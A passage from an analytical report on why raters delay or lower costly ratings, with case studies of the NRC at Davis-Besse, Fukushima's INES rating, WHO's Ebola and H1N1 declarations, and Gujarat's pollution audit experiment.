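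The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, replied on behalf of the commissioners in January 2003. He called most of the findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003). He wrote that the staff had unanimously agreed that seven more weeks posed no significant safety concern, and that they could consider cost only after reaching that conclusion. He said the bulletin had always allowed owners to justify a later date, and the draft order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy failed to do so. He also argued that the staff had been right about the cracks and that it was unfair to blame them for corrosion nobody knew about.

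Meserve was right about hindsight, but the same reasoning weakens his point about the cracks. The NRC had estimated the chance of a nozzle shooting out during the seven weeks at about 1 in 500, so those weeks would almost certainly have passed without an accident whether or not the decision was sound.

Meserve explained that the NRC had to prove a violation, such as a leak that the plant's licence prohibited, only if it based an order on one. The draft order relied on a potentially hazardous condition, so it needed no such proof. But the director had told the inspector general that he never intended to issue the order because he lacked a regulatory basis for it. Meserve replied that no senior staff member remembered the director expressing that doubt.

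GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the claim about FirstEnergy's finances. It didn't necessarily question the decision to delay, but it found that the NRC's process for reaching it lacked credibility. It also described a Catch-22 in which the NRC believed it needed proof of a leak to enforce the licence, but could get that proof only by shutting the reactor down to look.

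The two votes are the best evidence that the burden of proof shifted. Under the draft order, FirstEnergy had to show that its nozzles were sound, so uncertainty was a reason not to run the reactor. In the second vote, the staff voted on whether they expected an accident within seven weeks, which made uncertainty a reason to keep it running. A staff member could reasonably answer no and still think the risk was too high, as the three dissenters may have done.

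Cost was probably not the only reason for the change. The professors advising GAO blamed the arbitrary deadline, which left the NRC staff feeling that they had to justify a shutdown. The staff also had little practice at ordering shutdowns, since the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down in 28 years, after finding control room workers asleep in 1987. An engineer told the inspector general that the country might have only two sets of the inspection equipment, in which case a reactor shut down on 31 December could have stood idle for weeks before anyone could examine it.

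The most likely explanation is still that the NRC asked for more proof because the shutdown was expensive, although the NRC would not have paid for it. In the decision model from the start of this report, a high cost of acting is a legitimate reason to wait for a higher probability of harm. But Meserve's defence was that the NRC considers cost only after making sure that the public is safe. Under that rule, the cost of a shutdown should not affect how much evidence of safety the owner has to provide.

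GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance for shutdown decisions, including how good the evidence has to be. The NRC declined, saying that its existing rules were sufficient and that its most senior managers decided the unusual cases. It also objected that GAO's draft was not balanced (NRC 2004). GAO answered that without clearer guidance, NRC staff could reach very different decisions from the same information.

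## Fukushima's late level 7 rating

The NRC's colour grades lead to inspections that a plant's owner must pay for. The international scale for nuclear accidents carries no comparable duties, yet Japan took a month to give the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant the highest level. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami cut off the power the plant needed for cooling, and the fuel in three of its six reactors melted. At the peak, 160,000 people had to leave their homes, according to the International House of Japan (2026).

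### A scale for informing the public

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency brought experts together in 1990 to design the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". The designers intended each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below. A single death from radiation is enough for level 4. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was level 5, and the 1986 Chernobyl accident was level 7.

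The country where an accident happens assigns the level. Under the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), that country considers three kinds of evidence and uses whichever gives the highest level. Failed safety systems can justify at most a level 3, and damage inside the plant, such as melted fuel, at most a level 5. In practice, a reactor accident can reach level 6 or 7 only through the amount of radioactive material it releases into the environment. The manual gives releases in terabecquerels (TBq), or trillions of radioactive decays per second, and suggests thresholds equivalent to about 500 TBq of iodine-131 for level 5, 5,000 for level 6 and 50,000 for level 7.

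The IAEA tells countries not to use INES to decide on emergency measures, and not to infer the level from the measures taken. A government may evacuate people before anyone knows how much radioactive material has escaped, whereas the rating describes what has already happened. American plants don't have to use the scale when they report an emergency, according to the NRC's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*.

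### From level 3 to level 7

One official at the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), Japan's regulator, was responsible for the provisional ratings. The government's investigation committee described his reasons in an interim report published by the Cabinet Secretariat.

| Date in 2011 | Level | Evidence by then | Protective measures by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March, 00:30 | 3 | Emergency cooling had failed, and radiation was high in one turbine building | Evacuation within 3 km |
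| 12 March, night | 4 | Caesium near the plant, and a hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 | Evacuation within 20 km |
| 18 March | 5 for each of Units 1, 2 and 3 | A second hydrogen explosion, and estimates of 25% to 70% core damage | Sheltering indoors between 20 and 30 km |
| 12 April | 7 for the three units together | Two estimates of the total release | Plans to evacuate some areas beyond 20 km |

Kobori's *Fukushima crisis initially categorized as 'incident,' not accident*, in the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun*, gives the time of the first rating. The official chose level 3 because the reactors had no safety systems left, and level 4 because he concluded that more than 0.1% of the radioactive material in a core had escaped from the fuel. Level 5 required more than several percent to have escaped. On 14 and 15 March the plant's owner, TEPCO, told NISA that several tens of percent of the fuel in the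 three reactors was damaged. The official didn't count this as evidence for level 5, because damaged fuel doesn't necessarily release its contents. He changed his mind by 18 March, after further explosions and a sharp rise in radiation at the site.

Others had favored higher ratings sooner. France's nuclear regulator argued for a 5 or a 6 on 14 March, according to *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?* (Merrifield, 2011). Jeff Merrifield, a former NRC commissioner, was by then working for a nuclear contractor. In late March, members of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), an expert body outside the regulator, reportedly told the chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, that they considered the accident a 7. This report comes from a newspaper editorial, *Resolve needed for protracted struggle at “Level 7” Fukushima plant* (Hiroshima Peace Media Center), which doesn't identify its source.

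The accident did not become much worse between the level 5 and level 7 ratings. According to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* (2011), the most serious release into the air had occurred around 15 March, three days before Japan announced the level 5 rating.

### The calculation behind level 7

NISA estimated that the reactors had released 1.3 × 10¹⁷ becquerels of iodine-131 and 6.1 × 10¹⁵ of caesium-137. The manual multiplies caesium-137 by 40, because a given amount of it causes about 40 times the radiation dose. The total, as NISA explained in a statement released as Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), was therefore

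1.3 × 10¹⁷ + (40 × 6.1 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁷ becquerels,

or 370,000 TBq. The threshold for level 7 is "several tens of thousands" of terabecquerels, which the manual puts at about 50,000. The NSC made its own estimate, and both bodies later revised their figures:

| Estimate | Iodine-131 (TBq) | Caesium-137 (TBq) | Iodine equivalent (TBq) | Multiple of the level 7 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
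| NISA, 12 April | 130,000 | 6,100 | 370,000 | 7 |
| NSC, 12 April | 150,000 | 12,000 | 630,000 | 13 |
| NISA, 6 June | 160,000 | 15,000 | 770,000 | 15 |
| NSC, 24 August | 130,000 | 11,000 | 570,000 | 11 |
| Chernobyl, for comparison | 1,800,000 | 85,000 | 5,200,000 | 104 |

NISA had calculated the release from a computer model of the reactors, while the NSC had worked backwards from radiation measured outside the plant. The two April figures differ by a factor of 1.7, but this doesn't affect the rating because both are far above the level 7 threshold.

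Merrifield thought level 7 might be too high, since Chernobyl had released about ten times as much radioactive material and Japan had evacuated people promptly. But the release criterion does not depend on how well an evacuation goes, and the scale has no level above 7. If it continued upward, with each level representing a tenfold larger release, Chernobyl would be a 9 and Fukushima a 7 or an 8.

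### Why the rating took a month

Missing data is a good explanation for the first few days, when many of the plant's instruments had stopped working for lack of power. The IAEA later judged in *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) that the early evidence fitted any level from 3 to 7. But NISA announced single numbers from the low end of that range. The manual in force at the time already recommended provisional ratings based on judgement, and kept the release thresholds approximate because early estimates would be rough. The IAEA now suggests wording such as "at least Level 5" when the final level may be higher.

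The delay after 18 March is harder to excuse. On 17 March the official had asked the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), a technical body that assisted NISA, to model the reactors. The first results contained the data needed to calculate the release, but he considered them too unreliable to use because so many plant measurements were missing. In early April the NSC was preparing to publish its own estimate, and a government adviser who had worked on it proposed that NISA announce a new rating. The official went back to JNES and learned that its modeling put the release at several hundred thousand terabecquerels. JNES staff told him that this figure was still not accurate enough for a rating, but he used it because it agreed with the NSC's estimate.

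A provisional rating needs only a rough figure, and NISA's estimate would have justified level 6 even if it had been 70 times too high. It was reasonable to trust two independent estimates more than one, but officials treated uncertainty as a reason to keep the less alarming conclusion, as at Davis-Besse. The investigation committee didn't date the first JNES results, so it isn't clear how long NISA had evidence for a higher level. NISA probably under-rated the accident by delaying, although the official seems to have sincerely doubted the numbers.

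The IAEA warns that raising a provisional rating damages public trust, which may also have encouraged him to wait, since an official who has started low has a reason to be sure before moving up. But waiting also did harm at Fukushima, because the sudden jump to level 7 made people think the accident was getting worse. Merrifield thought a higher rating should have come a week or two earlier.

Japan's use of a procedure designed for single events may also have contributed to the low rating, but doesn't by itself account for it. According to the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011), Japan had issued eight separate ratings for Fukushima Daiichi and a neighbouring plant, and combined Units 1 to 3 only on 12 April. If those three reactors released 370,000 TBq between them, at least one must have released 123,000 or more, over twice the threshold for level 7. Separate ratings may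 still have drawn attention away from the total release and towards the damage in each core, which can't justify more than a 5.

NISA also had a conflict of interest. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power, and its minister also supervised the response to the accident, as the Government of Japan (2011) told the IAEA. In 2012 a commission appointed by Japan's parliament, NAIIC, blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. That conclusion was mainly about the failure to prevent the accident, so it is weak evidence about the ratings. The NSC was outside the ministry, but it didn't publish a release estimate until April either.

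There is better evidence that the government feared public alarm. On the afternoon of 12 March, a NISA spokesman, Koichiro Nakamura, told reporters that a core meltdown seemed to be occurring. NISA's director-general then learned that the Prime Minister's Office was concerned about the announcement and wanted to see such information before the press did. He told staff to get the office's approval before each press conference and had a colleague tell Nakamura to be careful what he said. Nakamura asked to be replaced. Later spokesmen avoided the term "core meltdown" or said it was unclear whether one had happened, and in April NISA adopted "fuel pellet melt" instead.

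This shows that political pressure changed how NISA described the reactors in the same days that it was rating them. But the investigation committee's account of the ratings mentions no instruction to keep them low. The official may have felt the same pressure as the spokesmen, but the evidence about his decisions more directly suggests that he was too cautious about the data.

### A rating with no evacuation attached

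The national government ordered evacuations independently of the INES level. It issued its first order, for people within 3 km, at 21:23 on 11 March, about three hours before NISA's first rating, and extended it to 20 km the next evening. If that evacuation had required a level 5, residents would have had to wait until 18 March, after the worst release. The IAEA lists keeping required actions independent of the INES level as good practice, and Fukushima strongly supports this.

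At most, the case therefore supports the weaker claim that embarrassment and fear of alarming the public can push ratings down. It doesn't support the claim that costly duties attached to ratings do so. The IAEA warns that plant operators may feel pressure to rate events too low, especially where people use the ratings to judge performance. In the decision model, C came from alarming the public. But L was small too, because people's safety didn't depend on the INES level and the official lost little by waiting.

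Evacuations were kept separate from INES, but some were still slow. On 16 March, monitors recorded more than 30 microsieverts an hour in parts of Iitate, Minamisoma and Namie. If that rate stayed constant, someone outdoors all the time would receive 20 millisieverts in four weeks. It would actually take longer, because radiation falls as iodine decays. The government waited until 11 April to announce plans to evacuate areas where people might receive that dose within a year. The INES rating can't explain the government's delay.

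A less prominent decision at Fukushima fits the thesis better. The prefecture was checking evacuees for contamination and required a full-body wash for anyone above 13,000 counts per minute. On 13 March visiting experts recommended raising the threshold to 100,000, because water and staff were short and washing sick people outdoors on freezing nights was dangerous. The NSC advised against the change the next day, but the prefecture went ahead, and the NSC accepted it on 19 March. Of more than 200,000 people checked, 102 were above the new threshold and another 901 needed only partial cleaning. The prefecture changed the threshold because the duty it triggered was burdensome, but the change was defensible, since washing could do harm and the new threshold came from an IAEA manual for emergency workers.

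The Torino scale for asteroid impacts, which runs from 0 to 10, leaves less room for judgement because a fixed formula sets the level from the probability of an impact and the energy it would release. Astronomers share their observations widely, and NASA and the European Space Agency calculate the probability separately, so others would notice if one of them published an unusually low figure. Asteroid 2024 YR4, then thought to be 40 to 90 metres across, reached level 3 in January 2025, when its chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 passed 1%. NASA's estimate rose to 3.1% on 18 February, then fell close to zero within a week as new observations narrowed down the orbit, and the rating returned to 0. The 1% estimate prompted a formal warning to governments and some planning by space agencies, but nobody had to evacuate a city or launch a spacecraft. The lack of costly duties may have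 made the higher ratings easier to publish, but so did the shared data and the fixed formula, and one asteroid can't show which mattered more.

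## Ebola in 2014 and the costs of declaring an outbreak

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, can declare a disease outbreak an international emergency. Like a rating on the nuclear scale, the declaration doesn't oblige governments to take the most expensive step that tends to follow, which is closing their borders. WHO usually advises against this, but many governments do it anyway, and the affected countries lose trade, visitors and sometimes the flights that bring in doctors.

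WHO declared Ebola in West Africa an emergency on 8 August 2014, two months after senior staff in its African office proposed it. Ebola is a virus that spreads through blood and other body fluids. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

### What WHO declares

The rules come from the International Health Regulations, which bind WHO's member states. WHO's *International health regulations* describes them as the legal framework for handling health emergencies that could cross borders. Since 1951 they have aimed to give the greatest protection against the spread of disease with the least interference in traffic. Governments rewrote them in 2005, partly because countries had been slow to report outbreaks such as SARS, a deadly respiratory disease that emerged in China in 2002.

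A government must always notify WHO of a few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS. For other events, it asks whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it. If at least two answers are yes, the government has 24 hours to notify WHO. The prospect of trade restrictions, a strong reason to keep quiet, is therefore also one of the legal grounds for reporting.

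WHO's director-general may then declare a public health emergency of international concern. The Regulations define this as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The director-general consults the affected country and a committee of outside experts before deciding. In 2014 the only choices were to declare an emergency or not. After declaring one, the director-general must recommend what countries should do, but countries don't have to follow the advice.

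The director-general is therefore the rater. The affected countries bear most of the cost of a declaration, and WHO bears some because it relies on governments for money and for access to outbreaks.

### Border restrictions after the declaration

When WHO declared the Ebola emergency, its expert committee advised against any general ban on travel or trade. In *Provoking Barriers*, Worsnop (2017) used newspapers and government documents to find out which of 194 countries imposed restrictions anyway, and when. Forty-four did, for example by cancelling flights, restricting visas or demanding certificates that travellers were free of Ebola. Only Gambia and Bahrain acted before the declaration, and the other 42 started on 9 August or later. Almost half of the 44 acted within about two weeks of the declaration.

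After allowing for the number of Ebola cases, Worsnop estimated that 1.29 more countries a day imposed restrictions in those two weeks than at other times, or about 18 more countries in all. The severity of the epidemic did not predict the restrictions. No country added new restrictions after about 90 days, although cases and deaths were still rising.

Something other than the declaration may have alarmed governments in early August. Spain confirmed a case on 7 August, for example, and countries imposed more restrictions when there was more news coverage. But restrictions were still unusually common in the two weeks after the declaration when Worsnop controlled for coverage. Worsnop also found that richer countries were no more likely than others to impose restrictions in those two weeks, which is evidence against the idea that rich countries became frightened, pressed WHO for a declaration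 and then closed their own borders.

This evidence still comes from one date in one epidemic. A second wave of restrictions came in October, after the first person caught Ebola inside the United States, so events other than a declaration can also trigger them. Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues (2022), in *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision*, found that more countries also imposed border restrictions around the time of WHO's declarations on COVID-19. According to *Travel restrictions and infectious disease outbreaks*, the travel industry's own decisions were also a significant reason for the loss of travel during the Ebola epidemic.

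Governments that ignored WHO's advice faced few consequences. WHO can publish their names, but it did not do so during the 2009 influenza pandemic or the Ebola epidemic, although more than 40 countries went beyond its recommendations each time.

### The messages of June 2014

The Associated Press obtained internal WHO emails and memos and published an investigation in March 2015, which appeared as CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*. With other reports from the same month, it gives this sequence:

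| Date in 2014 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | WHO announces an Ebola outbreak in Guinea |
| Mid-April | A WHO Ebola expert in Africa writes that the known cases are "the tip of an iceberg" and asks for help |
| 4 June | Lucien Manga, a WHO scientist, tells headquarters that senior staff in Africa have proposed declaring an emergency |
| 5 June | Sylvie Briand, who runs WHO's epidemic diseases department, replies that a declaration is a last resort |
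| 10 June | Briand, her superior Keiji Fukuda and others send a memo to the director-general, Margaret Chan |
| 9 July | The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) activates its emergency centre |
| Late July | A sick traveller carries Ebola from Liberia to Nigeria |
| 30 July | The president of Doctors Without Borders urges Chan to declare an emergency |
| 8 August | Chan declares the emergency, when nearly 1,000 people have died |

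Briand thought that a declaration would force WHO to make recommendations, which might hurt the affected countries without helping control the disease. She preferred "other diplomatic means for now". The memo of 10 June warned that Ebola might soon reach Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau, and that declaring an emergency, or even convening the expert committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act". Briand later told the Associated Press that for a developing country a declaration was like a death warrant.

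Guinea's government had its own reasons to keep the numbers down. Its health ministry shared only confirmed cases and deaths with WHO, leaving out suspected and probable ones. Pierre Formenty, a WHO Ebola expert, wrote in a trip report that the ministry did this to make the outbreak look smaller and reassure foreigners working in mining. Guinea has the world's largest reserves of bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium. The pilgrimage to Mecca was due in October, and new Saudi restrictions on pilgrims would have been a political problem for a mostly Muslim country. In June WHO sent Briand to persuade the Guineans to be more open. A government spokesman later said that officials had never tried to hide the scale of the outbreak.

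### WHO's defence

WHO spokeswoman Margaret Harris told reporters that "political considerations did not play a role" in the timing and that people had misread the documents, according to CTV News. WHO said that people crossed the borders between Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone so freely that an outbreak in all three did not show a wider international risk, and that this risk became clear only when the traveller reached Nigeria. Christopher Stokes of Doctors Without Borders called this "a very strange argument", since the disease was already in three countries.

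The Regulations support Stokes because they refer to a risk to other countries and make no exception for neighbours with open borders. In June, WHO's own staff also expected the disease to spread to three more countries.

A better explanation for the early delay is that the outbreak seemed to be ending. New cases fell in April, and Liberia reported none between 9 April and the end of May. Most earlier Ebola outbreaks had been small and short. WHO was also dealing with polio and MERS, a respiratory disease, and had cut its outbreak department by about a fifth in 2013.

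WHO's internal grades give some support to this explanation. WHO uses a separate scale, from 1 to 3, to decide how much help to send to an emergency. These grades do not normally prompt border closures, but WHO kept Ebola at grade 2 until late July, when it raised the grade to 3. If fear of border closures had been the only cause of the delay, WHO could have given the outbreak the highest internal grade much sooner.

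But staff shortages don't explain why WHO failed to convene the expert committee on Ebola before August. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) pointed out that Chan had convened a committee nine times on MERS without declaring an emergency. Those meetings kept governments informed about the disease. The June memo gives a diplomatic reason for not convening a committee on Ebola.

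The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), an independent group that reviewed WHO's response at WHO's request, found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring the emergency. It blamed the delays partly on poor data and slow decision-making, and partly on WHO's reluctance to challenge governments and its worries about their economies. The panel called the economic worries understandable. It added that WHO had been criticised for declaring an emergency over influenza in 2009, and that there was no level of warning between an ordinary outbreak and a full emergency.

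This contradicts Harris's denial. The Associated Press chose which documents to publish, and CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported that the AP had posted only six of them. But the panel also interviewed senior WHO staff. Together, the documents and the panel's findings are unusually direct evidence that a rater delayed a rating because of its cost. WHO under-rated the outbreak from about early June, when its staff knew that the disease was in three countries and expected it to reach more.

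### Whether an earlier declaration would have helped

Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's Ebola response, defended the delay, saying that people had reacted to the declaration by restricting travel instead of sending staff and money. In Global News' *Emails*, he added that the overall response had slowed after the declaration, so it was very hard to say what an earlier one would have done. Matthieu Kamwa, a former WHO doctor, replied that people had died because nobody acted.

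The order of events partly supports Aylward. The first new border restrictions came the day after the declaration, whereas the United States didn't promise 3,000 troops until 16 September. Britain, France, China and Cuba also sent or promised help after the declaration. The declaration may have encouraged them, but the epidemic had also become much worse by then.

In the decision model, a warning that prevents only part of the harm needs stronger evidence, so Aylward's argument is reasonable as an argument about whether to sound an alarm. It is irrelevant to whether the outbreak met the definition of an emergency. The declaration was both the official rating and the alarm, so WHO couldn't publish the rating without sounding the alarm.

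The International Health Regulations require the director-general to consider the risk of interference with international traffic when deciding whether to declare an emergency, so a concern about border closures wasn't clearly improper. The Regulations don't mention the risk of angering a government.

The panel recommended an intermediate level of alert, insurance payments for countries that suffer economic losses, and possible sanctions for governments that impose unjustified restrictions. WHO promised in its response to let member states discuss the intermediate level.

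### Governments that report late

WHO can rate an outbreak only if it knows about it, and governments have the same reason to delay reporting one. A late report may also mean that a country has too few doctors and laboratories to notice an outbreak. In *Concealing Disease* (2019), Worsnop tried to separate the two explanations using data on how quickly countries reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. Worsnop found evidence that unwillingness to report contributed to the delays, as well as inability, and concluded that better surveillance may not be enough unless reporting also does governments less economic and political harm.

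In a 2015 survey of the national offices that report to WHO, 40% were concerned that notifying WHO could damage their country's public image and 33% that it could harm tourism or trade, according to PreventionWeb's *Preparedness efforts for health threats*. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026) surveyed 56 people trained to investigate outbreaks. About 36% said fear of economic damage had a high impact on reporting, but half said the same of staff shortages, which ranked first. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages may not represent the region.

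Meningitis is a better test because the consequences of reporting it changed twice. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, studied reports from 54 African countries. After a 1987 outbreak among pilgrims in Mecca, Saudi Arabia required visiting pilgrims to be vaccinated. The vaccine cost $55, too much for many of them, and Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries known to have the disease. A country that reported cases could therefore make the pilgrimage harder for its citizens. In 1996, an international group began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that reported enough cases.

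While only the Saudi rule applied, the share of countries reporting any meningitis fell by about five percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend. Once countries could get vaccine by reporting cases, the share rose by about six points a year relative to the same trend. Neither policy covered measles, and reports of it showed no significant change. With measles as a comparison, the estimated fall in meningitis reporting was smaller and statistically weak, but the later rise remained clear.

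Reports fell most among countries with few past cases, which could more plausibly claim to have none. If vaccination had caused the fall by reducing the disease itself, reports should also have fallen substantially in the countries with the most cases. The paper also considers a new reporting method that WHO introduced with the vaccine programme. This method should have made the most difference in the group of countries most prone to meningitis, but reporting rose more outside that group.

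The study suggests that a benefit attached to a report can offset a cost, but it can't prove that the incentives caused the changes. The later rise also doesn't show that reports became more accurate, because countries now had a reason to report more cases.

### Cholera recorded as "acute watery diarrhoea"

Some governments reported cholera outbreaks as "acute watery diarrhoea", a less alarming name. It accurately describes a typical patient's symptoms and can be the right term to use before a laboratory has identified the cause. But governments also had a reason to avoid the word "cholera", because before 2005 the Regulations required them to report every case, and other countries had a long record of reacting harshly. In 1965, during a cholera outbreak in the Middle East and Central Asia, 33 countries went beyond the permitted measures, and some of them banned food imports or turned travellers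 away.

Ethiopia described large outbreaks in 2006, 2009 and 2011 as acute watery diarrhoea. In 2017 Lawrence Gostin, a professor of health law in Washington, accused Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who had been health minister during those outbreaks, of covering up cholera. Tedros was then a candidate to lead WHO, and Gostin was informally advising a rival. Tedros denied the accusation, saying that the outbreaks had occurred in remote places where laboratory testing was difficult, and went on to win the election.

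Sudan used the same term for an outbreak that began in 2016 and grew to more than 30,000 cases, while neighbouring South Sudan was reporting cholera. WHO used the Sudanese government's wording in its bulletins.

A lack of laboratories can explain why most patients were not tested, but not why an outbreak of that size was not called cholera for more than a year. A laboratory can usually identify cholera within a few days, and a few samples are enough to confirm an outbreak. Relabelling the outbreak did not require anyone to falsify the number of patients. But it can keep a country from getting vaccine from the international emergency stockpile, which generally requires laboratory evidence of cholera.

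### The 2009 influenza pandemic

In 2009 WHO faced pressure in both directions. A new strain of H1N1 influenza, known as swine flu, appeared in Mexico and the United States that spring, and WHO declared an international emergency on 25 April. It also had a separate six-phase scale for influenza pandemics, which measured how widely a virus was spreading, not how ill it made people. Phase 5 required sustained outbreaks in the community in at least two countries in one of WHO's regions. Phase 6, a pandemic, also required them in at least one country in another region.

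WHO announced phase 5 on 29 April. At its annual assembly in May, Britain, Japan, China and other countries asked it to consider severity before moving to phase 6. Many national plans tied expensive measures to that phase, and most patients were recovering without treatment. WHO did not declare phase 6 until 11 June, when 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 cases. By then, outbreaks in Japan and Australia had arguably met the geographical test.

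The governments had a good argument that a phase should reflect how dangerous the disease is if it triggers costly measures. But they asked for the redefinition during the event, when they already knew what the existing definition would cost them.

After the pandemic turned out milder than many had feared, critics made the opposite complaint. Several European governments had signed contracts that required them to buy vaccine if WHO declared phase 6, so manufacturers stood to gain from a higher rating, much as an AI developer may gain attention by calling its model dangerous. In 2010 an investigation in the *British Medical Journal* reported that some experts who had helped write WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had received money from drug companies. Critics also noticed that in May 2009 WHO had removed a reference to "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a description of pandemics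 on its website. WHO replied that severity had never been part of the formal definition.

In 2011, an official review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, an American public health expert, found no evidence of wrongdoing or of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. But it criticised WHO for having no consistent measure of severity, for its needlessly complicated phases and for keeping the names of its emergency committee's members secret during the pandemic, which made the suspicions harder to answer.

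The timing also fits poorly with the critics' theory, because WHO moved to phase 6 later than its own definition allowed. Money could still have influenced the design of the scale years earlier, but the review found no sign that it did. The pressure to keep the rating down is better documented, since governments applied it openly at the assembly.

WHO's later caution over Ebola may partly reflect the criticism it received in 2010. An analysis described by YFile, York University's news site, compared the responses to H1N1, Ebola and Zika, a virus that can cause birth defects. H1N1 was the least severe but brought the fastest international response. The analysis suggested that a fast response might require harm to American citizens. Three outbreaks are too few to establish that, but they show that severity alone doesn't determine how quickly the world reacts.

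### The new "pandemic emergency" level

Governments negotiated further changes to the Regulations after COVID-19. Drafts addressed weak surveillance and the fear of travel or trade restrictions, according to Think Global Health. WHO's members adopted the amendments in June 2024. They took effect in most countries on 19 September 2025, but the United States rejected them.

The amendments created a "pandemic emergency", a level above the existing one. To qualify, an outbreak must already be an international emergency and must be spreading widely in several countries, or be at high risk of doing so. It must also threaten to overwhelm their health systems and to cause substantial social or economic disruption, and it must require a faster and more closely coordinated international response. The director-general decides, again after taking expert advice.

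The Ebola panel had recommended the reverse, a lower level that WHO could use earlier and with less alarm. Negotiators considered such an early alert but left it out, so the first formal declaration a government in Guinea's position would face is still the full emergency. The new level could also create another threshold to avoid, because one of its criteria is disruption to trade and travel, which a declaration can make worse.

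The amendments also try to make a declaration more useful to affected countries. They require WHO to help countries obtain vaccines and other medical products during an emergency, and set up a mechanism to coordinate funding. A separate pandemic agreement, which governments adopted in May 2025, provides for participating manufacturers to offer WHO 20% of their production of relevant vaccines, medicines and tests during a pandemic emergency. If the meningitis results apply more widely, such benefits should encourage countries to report outbreaks. The 20% provision would also give manufacturers a reason to prefer a lower rating, whereas in 2009 they had reason to prefer a higher one.

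WHO's decisions in 2025 were easier than the one it faced in 2014. On 5 September it ended its emergency over the viral disease mpox because cases and deaths had fallen. Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, kept its own emergency in place because outbreaks were still growing in some countries. The two agencies were responsible for different areas, so both ratings could have been right. On 4 September the government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo announced an Ebola outbreak in Kasai province, but WHO did not declare an emergency over it. The outbreak ended in December with 64 cases. Unlike in 2014, health workers had a licensed vaccine, and the disease did not spread to another country.

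## Pollution audits in Gujarat before and after auditors' pay changed

The meningitis study could only compare reporting before and after a policy changed, but in the Indian state of Gujarat, economists and the pollution regulator ran an experiment. They changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors at randomly selected factories and kept the old arrangement at the others.

In the mid-1990s, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board had fewer than 150 technical officers to monitor more than 10,000 plants. After farmers sued over industrial waste on their land, the Gujarat High Court ordered an audit scheme in December 1996 (Pande and Datla, *Fighting Pollution with Data*, 2016). The plants most likely to pollute had to submit an audit every year. For each audit, an auditor visited the plant three times, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the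 Board. If a reading was over the legal limit, the Board could close the plant or cut off its water and electricity.

Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as companies choose and pay credit rating agencies. There were formal safeguards. For example, an auditor couldn't also work as the plant's consultant, and it could lose its certificate for false reporting. But auditors competed on price. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, although a full audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

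The Board thought the reports unreliable and made little use of them. In 2005 a group of dye manufacturers sued to end the scheme because the Board did nothing with the results. The High Court ruled against them in 2010 and ordered the Board to act on the audits.

### The new arrangement

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones.

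Each plant under the new rules had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund and nothing from the plant. Engineering colleges, which never audited plants of this kind, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

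Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old rules. Those plants' auditors had no warning that this might happen, and the Board did not receive the results.

### Readings just under the limit

The legal limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, 73% of the auditors' particle readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, and 7% were above it. When the colleges measured the same chimneys, 19% of readings were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

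The pattern was similar, though less extreme, across all eight pollutants in the study:

| Share of readings | Old rules: auditors | Old rules: rechecks | New rules: auditors | New rules: rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| Anywhere within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

Under the old rules, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the colleges' measurements. Under the new rules, the difference was about 5 points, but auditors still reported twice as many readings just under the limit as the colleges did.

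If plants had cleaned their emissions just enough to pass, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level that most plants could barely meet, the colleges' readings would have bunched as the auditors' did, but they didn't. The bunching among the Las Vegas restaurants might have been genuine, and Makofske had no second measurement to check it against.

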